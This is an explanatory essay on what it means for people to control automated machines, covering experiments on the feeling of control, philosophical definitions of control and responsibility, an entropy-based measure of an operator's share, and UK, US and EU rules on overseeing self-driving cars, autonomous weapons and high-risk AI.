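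The finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it. If reaction time and felt control were unrelated, a link this strong would appear by chance about 1.4 percent of the time. George and colleagues tested 15 links between behaviour and ratings, and this one would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The drivers were all aged 23 to 36 and from one university. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary.

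Drivers felt more in control under haptic shared control, where the computer kept pushing on the steering alongside them, than under traded control, where a light push gave them complete authority over it. Some mentioned that they always had access to the steering in shared control, and that takeovers in traded control were abrupt. Drivers who are given authority suddenly may find it harder to use, and may also feel less in control.

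Drivers also rated how well the car had understood their intentions. They gave higher ratings when they and the computer pushed against each other less, and this link remained significant after the strict correction. Yet the car followed a recorded path with fixed settings and never adapted to the driver, so it could not have understood the driver's intentions. George and colleagues conclude that designers may be able to create a feeling of mutual understanding by tuning how the controls respond, without making the machine more intelligent.

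People used similar words about robots that did adapt to them. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) analysed comments from users of two feeding robots. The first robot brought food to the user's mouth and paused when a microphone and motion sensor on a pair of glasses detected that the user was chewing or talking. The second monitored the user's face and head for signs of discomfort, and adjusted how fast it approached and how close it came.

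Users gave neither robot explicit commands, yet many said they felt in control. Of the 15 comments about each robot's responsiveness, 11 for the first robot and 13 for the second described feeling in control. One user with a motor impairment said, "I'm in control of the meal." Several users of the second robot thought it understood them.

These users did influence the robot, because it waited if they kept chewing. Chewing therefore worked as a control input, although nobody chewed in order to send a command. The feeding robots show that people can feel in control without giving deliberate commands, but not that they can do so without any influence. The users' influence was imperfect, because the first robot sometimes missed that a person was still chewing, and some users felt they had to hold unnaturally still.

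A few users preferred a version of the first robot that waited for them to open their mouths, because this gave them a clear signal to use. Gupta and colleagues had a single researcher sort the comments from each study. Only two of the 43 users had a motor impairment, and people who depend on such a robot every day might care more about a reliable way to stop it.

### Sliders and buttons that do nothing

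Some controls have no effect. According to Smithsonian Magazine, New York deactivated its pedestrian crossing buttons long ago, and many office thermostats probably serve only to discourage complaints. A pedestrian who presses a deactivated button still sees the light change eventually, as they expected.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, studied the same effect in social media by giving people settings that were supposed to change which posts appeared in their feeds. People were more satisfied with a feed that had such settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, users often blamed themselves, even if the setting was random, and so had no reason to suspect the setting.

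A later study, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), found a much weaker effect. In it, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed with no setting, a working setting or a fake one. The fake setting was a slider that supposedly adjusted how popular the posts were but actually put them in random order. It raised satisfaction only slightly. Vaccaro worked on both studies.

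Hsu and colleagues also tested why a fake slider might please people. Users might expect a better feed and then see one, enjoy clicking on things, value having a control even if they never touch it, or like a random mix of posts. Satisfaction rose only among people who had used the slider, so having it on the screen was not enough. This result fits the first explanation.

However, a person can be satisfied with a feed without feeling in control of it, just as Mol's participants accepted a robot that left them little autonomy.

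Since studies of lotteries in the 1970s, many psychologists have believed that merely choosing a ticket makes people feel more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons tested this in 17 experiments with 10,825 people (*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, 2021). Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted, unless it really did improve their chances.

### Acting, choosing and getting the expected result

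These results make more sense if people infer that they are in control from several cues, mainly that they acted, chose what to do, and got the result they expected.

A long-standing theory, the comparator model, explains the feeling of control by the result of an action. When a person moves, the brain predicts what they will see or feel and compares the prediction with what happens. A match produces a feeling of control, and a mismatch weakens it. Cue-integration theory adds that people also use other information, such as how well the task went, and give more weight to whichever cue seems more reliable.

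Ueda and colleagues use this theory to explain their cursor results. With 33 percent help, people could not tell exactly where the cursor should have been, so they gave little weight to a small mismatch and relied on their good performance instead. With 95 percent help, the cursor stayed on the target even when their hands did not, and the mismatch was too large to ignore. Ueda and colleagues expect the turning point to differ between machines. On a tanker, which responds slowly to the helm, an operator can't easily predict the result of each input and might still feel in control with more than 90 percent automation.

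People can feel more in control after a good result, even if it is partly luck. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), people steered a dot to a target that changed colour unpredictably. The target's colour when the dot arrived decided whether they succeeded, so people did almost the same things in successful and failed trials. They still reported more control over the dot after a success.

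Choosing an action also affects how much control people feel. *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* covers three experiments in which people rated their control lower when researchers made it harder to select an action, for example by showing them ambiguous signals. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, describe another experiment in which people felt most in control when they had many actions to choose from and least when they had only one.

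In Chen and Zhang (2025), *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, 43 students inflated a balloon on a screen. Each pump earned money, but they lost that balloon's earnings if it burst. The conditions differed only in how the pumping began. At one extreme, the student started it by pressing any key at any time, and at the other, the computer started by itself. The computer then did all the pumping, and the student could stop it at any moment.

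Students decided when to stop in every condition, and this was the only decision that affected the money. They still felt less in control of the inflation, and took fewer risks, when the computer did more to start it. These results don't necessarily conflict with the lottery experiments, because a person can feel that they started something without expecting it to turn out better. Klusowski and colleagues studied whether people felt more likely to get a good result, whereas Chen and Zhang asked how far people felt in control of the inflation.

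The three cues differ in how easily an algorithm can supply them without giving people any influence. Getting people to act is simple, because a machine can require an input that has no effect. The cursor in Ueda's study disappeared if people stopped moving the joystick for more than a second, even at 100 percent help, when the joystick did nothing. But acting alone did not preserve the feeling of control, which was lower at 100 percent help than without help.

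A machine can also offer options that all lead to the same result, as the fake slider did. The lottery experiments and the slider's small effect suggest that this often fails to make people feel in control, at least when they are judging what they will get.

The expected result is the easiest cue to supply convincingly. If the algorithm works toward the person's goal and is good at reaching it, the person sees the result they wanted. Sometimes people feel some control over an expected result even when they did nothing to produce it. In their account of the dot experiment, Wen and colleagues describe earlier work in which people kept still and looked at themselves in a mirror while a helper's arms reached forward from behind them and moved. When the people heard each movement announced in advance, they felt some control over the helper's hands.

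A more capable algorithm can therefore make people feel more in control, the opposite of what an algorithm-based definition would suggest. In another of Chen and Zhang's experiments, people felt more in control when an automated adviser was more reliable. But Chen and Zhang also cite an earlier study in which operators felt more in control of a less reliable system, perhaps because they had to think harder about what it was doing.

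Some researchers would like to use the gap between operators' feeling of control and their actual influence. Ueda and colleagues suggest that leaving operators a small contribution may preserve their feeling of control and still provide nearly all the benefit of automation. Pagliari and colleagues note that an illusion of control might keep operators engaged with a task, though they say the ethical problems are obvious. Ueda's experiment did not include a failure of the automation, so it can't show whether people who feel in control with 90 percent assistance would notice a fault and take over in time.

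Operators can learn more about their influence by trying something that the algorithm would not do. In the cursor task, anyone who deliberately steered 100 pixels off the target at 90 percent help would have seen the cursor stray by only 10 pixels. In the dot game, a student who tried to turn away from the square would have found that the key did nothing. Neither group had any reason to try this, because they all wanted to hit the target. On a real road, a driver can't safely test who is steering by swerving towards a motorcyclist. Such tests also would not reveal what some software does. A 737 MAX pilot could have tried every control on a normal flight without discovering what MCAS would do after a sensor failed.

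## What makes someone count as controlling a machine?

People can feel in control of a machine that does not respond to their inputs, so this feeling does not establish who controls it. Several philosophers and one school of psychology have tried to work out what control requires. They disagree about whether controllers must know or perceive anything about the machine, and whether someone who never gives it an input can control it.

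### Getting the machine into the state one wants

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers the simplest definition in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will. A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. According to Danny Reviews' *Elbow Room*, Dennett thinks most of the fuss about free will comes from imaginary powers that might interfere with people's choices. The definition rules out some of these powers as controllers. The distant past, for example, may have caused everything a person does, but it has no desires, so it doesn't control anybody.

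By this definition, whether someone controls a machine depends on what they can bring about with it. After several MCAS commands, a 737 MAX pilot who wanted to raise the nose could not do so with the elevators alone, and so had lost control of pitch, however firmly they held the column. Neither the complexity of the software nor the detail of the operator's input matters here. For example, a driver who steers to the station and a passenger who types "station" may both be able to get the car there.

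Whether an operator has full control depends on which of the machine's states count as normal. An Airbus in its usual control law prevents the pilot from pulling it into a stall. The pilot's control is incomplete if a stall counts as a normal state, but may be complete if it doesn't. A manufacturer could then make an operator's control look complete by counting fewer states as normal. One way to avoid this is to name the states that matter, such as altitude or heading, and assess control over each separately. Control over each can also vary by degree, depending on how reliably the operator gets the result they want and how finely they can choose it.

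"Can" is harder to define, because it may require knowledge as well as physical ability. Anyone can turn the dial of a safe to the right numbers, but only a person who knows the combination controls the lock. The Lion Air pilots who crashed were physically able to stop MCAS but didn't know how.

A defender of Dennett can reply that A must be able to produce the wanted state on purpose, not by luck. This seems right, and it brings the operator's perception into the definition, because the operator needs true beliefs about what the inputs do. Feelings still don't matter. A nervous driver who doubts every turn but always ends up where they meant to go has control on this account.

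### Keeping a perception steady

William Powers, an American researcher, argued in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) that people and animals act to keep what they perceive close to a reference, the value they want it to have. For example, a driver in a gusty crosswind keeps the view of the lane nearly constant by continually moving the steering wheel. Someone who watched only the driver's hands would see no sense in the movements.

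Powers liked to demonstrate this with two rubber bands knotted together. One person holds an end and tries to keep the knot above a dot on the table, while another person pulls the other end around. The first person can do this by watching only the knot and ignoring the other hand, though onlookers tend to say that the first person is copying the second person's hand in reverse.

The arithmetic is that of any feedback loop:

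perception = effect of action + disturbance

effect of action = gain × (reference − perception)

Suppose the driver wants the car 0 centimetres from the middle of the lane, a gust would push it 100 centimetres to the right, and the gain is 99. The two equations balance when the driver's steering moves the car 99 centimetres to the left, leaving it 1 centimetre right of the middle. A real driver reaches this balance gradually, but the result explains why a good controller's actions are nearly equal and opposite to the disturbances, while the thing being controlled hardly changes.

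In this theory, a perception is a signal that the controller compares with a reference. It need not be conscious, since even a thermostat has one, so the theory doesn't make control depend on feeling in control. To test for control, an observer pushes on whatever the person seems to be controlling and checks whether something opposes the push. The observer then blocks the person's view or holds their hands and checks whether the opposition stops. In Ueda's cursor experiment at 100 percent help, the cursor would have stayed on target whatever the person did with the joystick, so the person was not controlling it.

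One objection to Powers's account is that an operator's perceptions can be wrong. If a speedometer reads 10 percent low, a driver who holds the needle at 100 km/h is travelling at about 111. Supporters of Powers can answer that the driver controls the reading, and controls the speed only as far as the reading is accurate. By the same reasoning, if French investigators were right about the mode error, the Strasbourg crew controlled a number on a panel while the autopilot flew a descent they did not intend. This answer is consistent, but passengers' safety depends on the actual descent, so an account of control meant to improve safety must also require that the operator's perception be accurate.

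Powers's theory is more useful for explaining why some software helps an operator and some works against them. A contributor to Closed Loop, a journal about the theory, compares controlling a hammer with controlling a person. A hammer has no goals, so it never resists, while a person is also a control system and will push back against a result they don't want. Software with a feedback loop can behave in either way. When a pilot commands a roll rate of zero, the inner loop takes that rate as its reference and works to maintain it. MCAS had its own rule for when the nose was too high, so it and the pilots moved the stabilizer in opposite directions.

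### The learner driver and the instructor

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza studied a different problem, which is how much control people need over their own behaviour before others can fairly hold them responsible for it. In *Responsibility and control* (1998), they base responsibility on what they call guidance control. In one of their examples, a learner driving a car with dual controls turns right. The instructor is happy with that and does nothing, but would have used the second set of controls to turn right if the learner had tried to go anywhere else.

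The learner guided the car to the right and so had guidance control, but lacked regulative control, the power to make the car go another way. Fischer writes in *Responsibility and Self Expression* that an agent can be in control of his behaviour "without having control over it". In *My Way Precis*, a summary of his framework, he explains that he separates the two kinds of control because people's status as responsible agents should not depend on the subtle theories of physicists. If physics showed that nobody could ever have acted otherwise, people would lose regulative control but could keep guidance control.

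Guidance control has two parts. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, at least moderately well. A driver who would brake for a child, pull over for an ambulance and slow down on ice has such a process, even on a day when none of these happens, but a driver having a seizure does not. Second, the process must be the person's own. This requires people to see themselves as agents whose choices affect the world, to accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices, and to base both beliefs on the evidence.

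An engineer might object that the learner's steering made no difference, since the car would have turned right anyway. The students who had the computer's help in the dot experiment were in much the same position, since a student who made no mistakes steered the whole way but could not have steered anywhere else. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that responsibility depends on what actually happened. If the learner hits a cyclist while turning right, it would be odd to excuse the learner because of something the instructor might have done but did not. That reply works for blame, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to know whether an operator could stop a machine from doing harm.

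The belief in one's own agency is the more doubtful requirement. Suppose an operator approves every recommendation a computer makes and sincerely thinks, "The computer decides, not me." On this account, that thought may be enough to free the operator from responsibility. Such beliefs do affect what people do. A driver who thinks the software is steering won't turn the wheel, even if turning it would work. This explains why the belief usually accompanies control, but it doesn't justify letting a careless operator escape blame by holding it.

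### People who control a machine without touching it

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) extended these ideas from a person's mind to an arrangement of people and machines. It responded to the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared a responsibility gap, in which a weapon might kill someone unlawfully without anybody being answerable for it. Campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" but had not agreed on what that meant. The paper proposed two conditions for such control, which resemble the two parts of guidance control.

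The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can always be traced to at least one person involved in its design or operation. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others could fairly hold them to account for it.

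Suppose an automated car passes a school while its only passenger is asleep. The car slows down because children are near the road, which its designers and the city both have reason to want. An engineer at the company knows how well the car detects children and accepts responsibility for letting it drive there. Both conditions may then hold, even though nobody is giving the car any input and the passenger has no control over it.

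Operating the controls is not enough either. The 737 MAX pilots continually moved the column and the trim switch, but MCAS was responding to a faulty sensor, not to any reason that a pilot, an engineer or a regulator had for lowering the nose, so the tracking condition was not met. The tracing condition might still have been met, because people at Boeing knew how the software worked. A machine can meet one condition without the other, and this can leave the people on board in great danger.

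On this account, somebody's perception matters because tracing requires at least one person to understand the machine accurately. That person need not be the operator, and nobody has to feel in control of the machine.

The blogger tsvibt (2022) describes control transmission, in which X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z. In this sense, an engineer who decides how strongly a car reacts to a child near the kerb controls the car's speed outside schools, even years after finishing the software. The influence is large because it reaches every car with that software, but it is slow, so the engineer can't do anything when a ball rolls into the road in front of one particular car.

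Critics may therefore say that the account describes responsibility and only calls it control. They have a point, since in ordinary speech a person who can no longer intervene has lost control. But Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven designed the concept to close responsibility gaps, and for that purpose a decision made in an office can matter more than what the driver does at the wheel. Still, a successful trace does not show that somebody could have prevented the accident at the time.

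### Is "tracking reasons" too vague to test?

It is hard to tell whether a car tracks human reasons. The passenger wants to arrive on time, a cyclist wants more room, the residents want less traffic and the manufacturer wants fewer warranty claims. The condition doesn't settle whose reasons take priority. It also leaves open whether a car that brakes for 99 pedestrians out of 100 is tracking the reason to protect them. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) accepts the general approach but finds an ambiguity that must be resolved before designers can apply it.

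The driving study by George and colleagues looked for measurable signs of this kind of control. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to make the idea usable for any autonomous system. He largely accepts the criticism that it is vague. He writes that meaningful human control, as a philosophical concept, does not yet give enough explicit guidance for safety-critical machines, and that researchers who have tried to provide that guidance have produced interpretations that seem to be diverging.

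Calvert's framework builds on a proximity scale from research on automated driving, which arranges people's reasons by their distance from the machine's movements. Distal reasons, such as a society's wish for safe streets, explain why a system adopts a strategy, and proximal ones, such as a driver's intention to change lane, explain how it carries the strategy out. Calvert breaks a system into its parts and matches these with the people, organisations and processes at each distance. For an automated car, the list would include the regulator, the designer and the driver, and how each can affect the car. Regulators and designers can change the car through explicit updates, and drivers can improve their control through training and experience.

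The list improves on asking whether "a human" is in control. Calvert points out that one earlier framework for weapons concentrates on the operator and leaves out the many other people who influence the weapon. An investigator who used it might never think to question whoever chose the software's settings.

Part of the idea can also now be measured. Calvert describes a model, developed earlier with colleagues, that rates how far each person connected with an automated car could exert meaningful control and produces a score for tracing. Tracking is harder to score, because somebody must first decide which reasons the car ought to respond to. Another proposal he reviews, by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, avoids this problem by using if-then rules for weapons. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part states what a person must do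 to control it. An inspector could check whether an operator had followed such a rule. People would have to settle the moral argument about how to write the rules before anyone used the weapon.

Calvert derived his principles from published work on defence, driving and healthcare, and from related concepts. That is a reasonable way to collect what researchers agree on, but only a trial could show whether two inspectors applying the framework to the same machine would reach the same verdict.

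### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, quantify the share of the outcomes that comes from the operator rather than the machine. They call this share causal responsibility, which is different from blame. An operator can be to blame for neglecting their duty even if their actions contributed almost nothing to the outcome.

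The measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. If an event has two possible outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, its entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Let Z be the outcome and Y the machine's output. The operator's share is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the machine's output is known, divided by the total uncertainty:

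share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

For example, a machine might recommend accepting half of all loan applications and rejecting the other half, while an operator makes the final decision. If the operator follows the machine 90 percent of the time, whichever way it recommends, half of all applicants still get a loan, so the total uncertainty about the decision is 1 bit. Someone who has seen the recommendation can predict the decision correctly 90 percent of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits, so the operator's share is 0.47.

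| How often the operator follows the machine | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 0% | 0 |

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that detects objects and classifies them as targets or not. The operator sees the machine's classification, has some independent information, and decides whether to fire. Douer and Meyer assume that the operator is rational, knows how reliable the machine is and gives its advice the right weight. They assign the person and the machine each a detection sensitivity, which measures how well each can tell targets from other objects.

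When the machine is set to pursue the results the operator wants, the operator's share depends mainly on the ratio of their sensitivities. It falls below 20 percent if the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and almost to zero if it is more than triple. The operator still makes the final decision about every shot, but a sensible person has little reason to depart from the output of a much more sensitive machine.

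The share is also the same whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval or fires unless the operator objects. These arrangements are different levels of automation, but an operator who has enough time will make the same decisions from the same information in both. In practice, the time limit may be the most important feature of a veto, and the model leaves time out. The model also assumes that the operator's behaviour is stable, so it doesn't directly apply to somebody who is still learning or getting tired.

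Douer and Meyer conclude that simplistic demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading and futile. They warn that an operator with a tiny share may still take the blame when something goes wrong. The warning is fair, but an operator's small share doesn't mean that people in general had little influence. The formula assigns everything the machine's output determines to the machine, including whatever its designers decided, such as how certain the weapon must be before it classifies an object as a target.

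### The operator who tosses a coin

Suppose the loan officer ignores the machine and decides each application by tossing a coin. Knowing the machine's recommendation then doesn't help predict the decision, so the officer's share is 1, the highest possible score. Douer and Meyer state that the share is 1 whenever the outcome is independent of the machine, and they interpret this as full human responsibility. The machine contributes nothing here, but the officer isn't directing the outcome towards anything either. The formula counts whatever the machine doesn't explain as the person's contribution, whether it comes from judgement or chance.

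Two other operators get strange scores. One always does the opposite of what the machine recommends, yet scores 0 because the machine's output predicts the decision perfectly. The other examines every application carefully and independently, but the machine is so good that the operator and the machine always agree. This operator also scores 0, the same as one who approves everything without looking.

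Douer and Meyer can defend the theoretical version of the model by saying that it assumes a rational operator, who wouldn't toss coins when useful information was available. But they also want to apply the measure to the way people really behave, where that assumption fails. Anyone who finds a high score there also has to check whether the operator's departures from the machine's advice made the results better or worse.

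They consider and reject a rival measure, which computer scientists developed for groups of agents. It depends on how many other things would have to change before one agent's action made the difference to the outcome. If that number is N, the agent's responsibility is 1/(N + 1). Suppose all eleven members of a committee vote for a motion that needs six votes. One member's vote would have been decisive only if five others had voted against, so each member's responsibility is one sixth.

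An operator who approves everything without looking would get very different scores on the two measures. If the weapon can't fire without approval, withholding approval would have prevented the shot with no other change, so N is 0 and the operator's responsibility is 1. On the entropy measure, the operator's responsibility is 0. Douer and Meyer object that the measure based on N covers one known set of events after the fact, whereas a designer needs an average over many possible future events.

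The rival measure is closer to actual influence, meaning how far the outcome would change if the input changed. By that standard, the operator could have stopped every shot. The entropy measure describes how much of that influence the operator used. A regulator would need both scores to see that the operator could have refused but never did, because someone who knew only the share of 0 might wrongly conclude that the operator couldn't refuse.

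### Students sorting rectangles

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, by Douer and Meyer (2019), compares the model's predictions with what people did and how responsible they felt. Sixty students acted as quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. A small square turned red if a machine classified the item as defective and green if not. The student then accepted or rejected the item and immediately learned whether the decision was correct.

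The researchers changed the overlap to make the task easier for half of the students, who then judged items more accurately on their own. Every student worked with two machines, one that classified 87 percent of items correctly and one that classified 69 percent correctly. Afterwards the students rated statements on a scale from 1 to 7, including one that they had relied more on the machine than on their own abilities. These ratings gave a score for how responsible they felt. In a second experiment, 30 students with the harder task used two machines that were equally good at telling the items apart. One balanced missed defects against false alarms to suit the students' rewards. The other was overcautious, catching nearly every defective item but also flagging 65 percent of the good ones.

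| Student's own accuracy | Machine | Share predicted for an ideal operator | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worse | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Better | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Worse | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Better | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low (second experiment) | Better | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | Better, but overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

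The model predicted the pattern well, apart from one large error in both experiments. Students with low accuracy should have left nearly everything to the better machine, but their measured share was almost four times the model's optimum. Because they overestimated their own ability, they and the machine together told good items from bad less well than the machine did alone. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square. Much of their extra share was therefore harmful, which is a milder form of the coin-toss problem.

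The overcautious machine could tell good items from bad as well as the other machine in that experiment, but the students' share nearly doubled, from 43 to 85 percent. They disagreed with it more because it weighed the two kinds of mistake differently from them. How much an operator contributes therefore depends partly on whether the machine is working towards the same result as the operator, which a definition based only on the algorithm's capability would leave out.

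Felt responsibility closely followed the measured share, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six rows of the table. This suggests that felt control is much more reliable than it appeared in the cursor and dot experiments. But the students here could see the machine's advice, knew which decisions were their own and got immediate feedback. The questions were also about how much they had used the machine, so the answers are closer to factual estimates than to feelings of being in control. And a correlation between six averages can hide large errors by individuals.

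The ratings may also have been accurate partly for the wrong reason. In Douer and Meyer's analysis, the students' opinion of the machine's ability explained the ratings better than the share they had actually contributed. If that opinion shaped the ratings, a machine that only looked impressive might make operators feel less responsible without changing what they did, though the experiment didn't test this.

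Investigators and managers usually have to judge an operator from the outside. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), 30 pairs of students did the harder version of the task with both the worse machine and the better one. One student in each pair made the decisions, while the other sat behind and watched everything, including the machine's advice and the results.

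| | Worse machine | Better machine |
|---|---|---|
| Measured share of the person deciding | 81% | 49% |
| Responsibility as that person rated it (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Responsibility as the observer rated it (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Both groups understood that the person deciding had contributed less with the better machine, but the observers saw a smaller difference. The students who made the decisions rated the worse machine as less able than themselves, although the researchers had made the two equally able, so they tended to blame the machine for mistakes that were just as much theirs. Douer and Meyer also mention their earlier research on a factory control room, where managers held the operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the operators' contribution justified.

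## What follows for the oversight of automated systems?

Managers can compare an operator's decisions with a machine's advice after the event, but lawmakers have to decide beforehand who must watch a machine and who will be responsible for what it does. Their rules for cars, weapons and AI mostly depend on what a person is doing, or could still do, while the machine runs, rather than on how detailed the operator's inputs are, how the operator feels or how complex the software is.

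### Who moves the car and who watches it

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if it is "controlled not by an individual but by equipment of the vehicle" and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". Control here means control of the vehicle's motion, so a passenger who only names a destination presumably isn't controlling the car.

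The monitoring condition matters most for cars that can already steer themselves. Suppose two such cars are on the same motorway, and the people in the driver's seats keep their hands in their laps. One person must watch the road and be ready to grab the wheel, while the other may read a book. Their inputs are identical, but only the second person's car could count as autonomous. In *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, the law firm Slaughter and May therefore expects "hands off, eyes on" steering to fail the test.

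On the wording of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car would not be travelling autonomously if a person were monitoring it, ready to brake, even over a video feed in a distant control room. Monitoring by a distant computer would not have this effect, because the Act counts software and outside electronics that interact with the car as part of its equipment.

If monitoring were the only condition, a driver who stopped watching the road in a "hands off, eyes on" car would make that car autonomous. The self-driving test prevents this by also requiring that somebody designed or adapted the car to travel autonomously, and that it can do so safely and legally in the place and circumstances concerned. The software's capability therefore matters under the Act, but it determines whether the car may drive without a person, not whether a person is in control.

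The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also creates the role of "user-in-charge" for a person who sits in the vehicle, in a position to exercise control, while an approved automated feature drives. This person is generally not guilty of an offence arising from the way the car drives. If the car needs them to take over, it must give them enough notice to prepare and do so, and must cope safely if they don't. Once the notice period ends, they can be liable for the driving again. The Act's rule is stricter about time than the SAE levels, which describe who should take over but not how much warning that person gets.

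The Act received Royal Assent in 2024, but the law firm SHMA, in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, described these rules as still not in force. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilots of commercial self-driving services from spring 2026 and implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

### Whether a weapon needs its operator again

American military policy focuses on the choice of target. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." A semi-autonomous weapon may track targets, rank them and time its own shots, but it is meant to attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen.

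An operator can therefore specify a great deal and still have an autonomous weapon. Suppose one officer spends a day programming a drone's route, search area, hours of operation and types of target, and the drone then picks its own targets. Another officer taps once on a tank on a screen, and a missile guides itself to that tank. The first officer gave far more detailed inputs, but only the second chose a specific target.

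The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon also does not depend on sophistication. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and attack radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s, arguably met the definition. Anduril's newer Altius drones can recognise targets and coordinate in swarms, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still decide whether an Altius attacks, which makes it semi-autonomous in use.

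The Altius shows a problem with the two definitions. A weapon counts as autonomous based on what it can do but as semi-autonomous based on what people intend it to do, so a drone that can attack alone, but whose users always require approval, seems to fit both. Senior officials must review weapons that have both kinds of mode, which partly addresses the problem. It is less clear what happens when an autonomous attack is prevented only by a standing order or a software setting that somebody could quickly change.

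Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that U.S. Department of Defense policy does not require a human "in the loop", though Pentagon officials often cite such a rule. The policy requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting.

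Some of the other requirements are easier to check. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input. Its interface must clearly show the system's status and how to switch functions on and off. Before a weapon enters service, officials must confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

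"Operator-supervised" weapons choose their own targets but let an operator stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and the operator may have too little time to judge whether to do so. These weapons are exempt from the senior review when they defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. Suppose a radar detects ten missiles 9 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second. They will arrive in 30 seconds, so a supervisor has 3 seconds to consider each one. The supervisor has the authority to stop the weapon but little chance of telling a missile from an airliner in that time. The exemption can still be reasonable because a slower defence might get everybody on the ship killed, but the quality of the supervision does not justify it.

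The directive does use the algorithm for one purpose. Senior officials must review an approved autonomous weapon again if engineers change its algorithms so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. This is sensible because a new algorithm can make old tests irrelevant even if the operator's controls look the same. The directive does not cover mines or autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, so it would not apply to an AI agent that attacked computers.

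### Changes to the weapons rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department until 3 September to update the 2023 directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". It defines steerability separately, as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. A well-trained weapon that nobody could recall after launch could be steerable but not controllable.

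Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill with more detailed requirements. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to allow supervision, provide ways to intervene or end an operation, and include fail-safes for manual control. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not its use in choosing nuclear targets. A president could then decide to launch while relying on a target list compiled by AI.

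Nobody has settled how much of a machine's later action one human decision can cover. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm hunts for them one by one, it may be carrying out the commander's choice or making its own. A tank moving at 30 km/h travels 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the search area could exceed 300 square kilometres and contain many vehicles the commander never saw.

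AI may also influence the decision before any weapon is involved. In *Defining Autonomy*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software-run "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would cover a case that inspecting each weapon misses. Software may propose a target, rank it first and recommend the missile. If an officer then selects that target, the missile counts as semi-autonomous, even if the officer had seconds to decide and no other information.

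### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers civilian uses, specifies what overseers must be able to do rather than sorting systems by how much a person controls them. Under Article 14, a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, must be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to bring the system "to a halt in a safe state".

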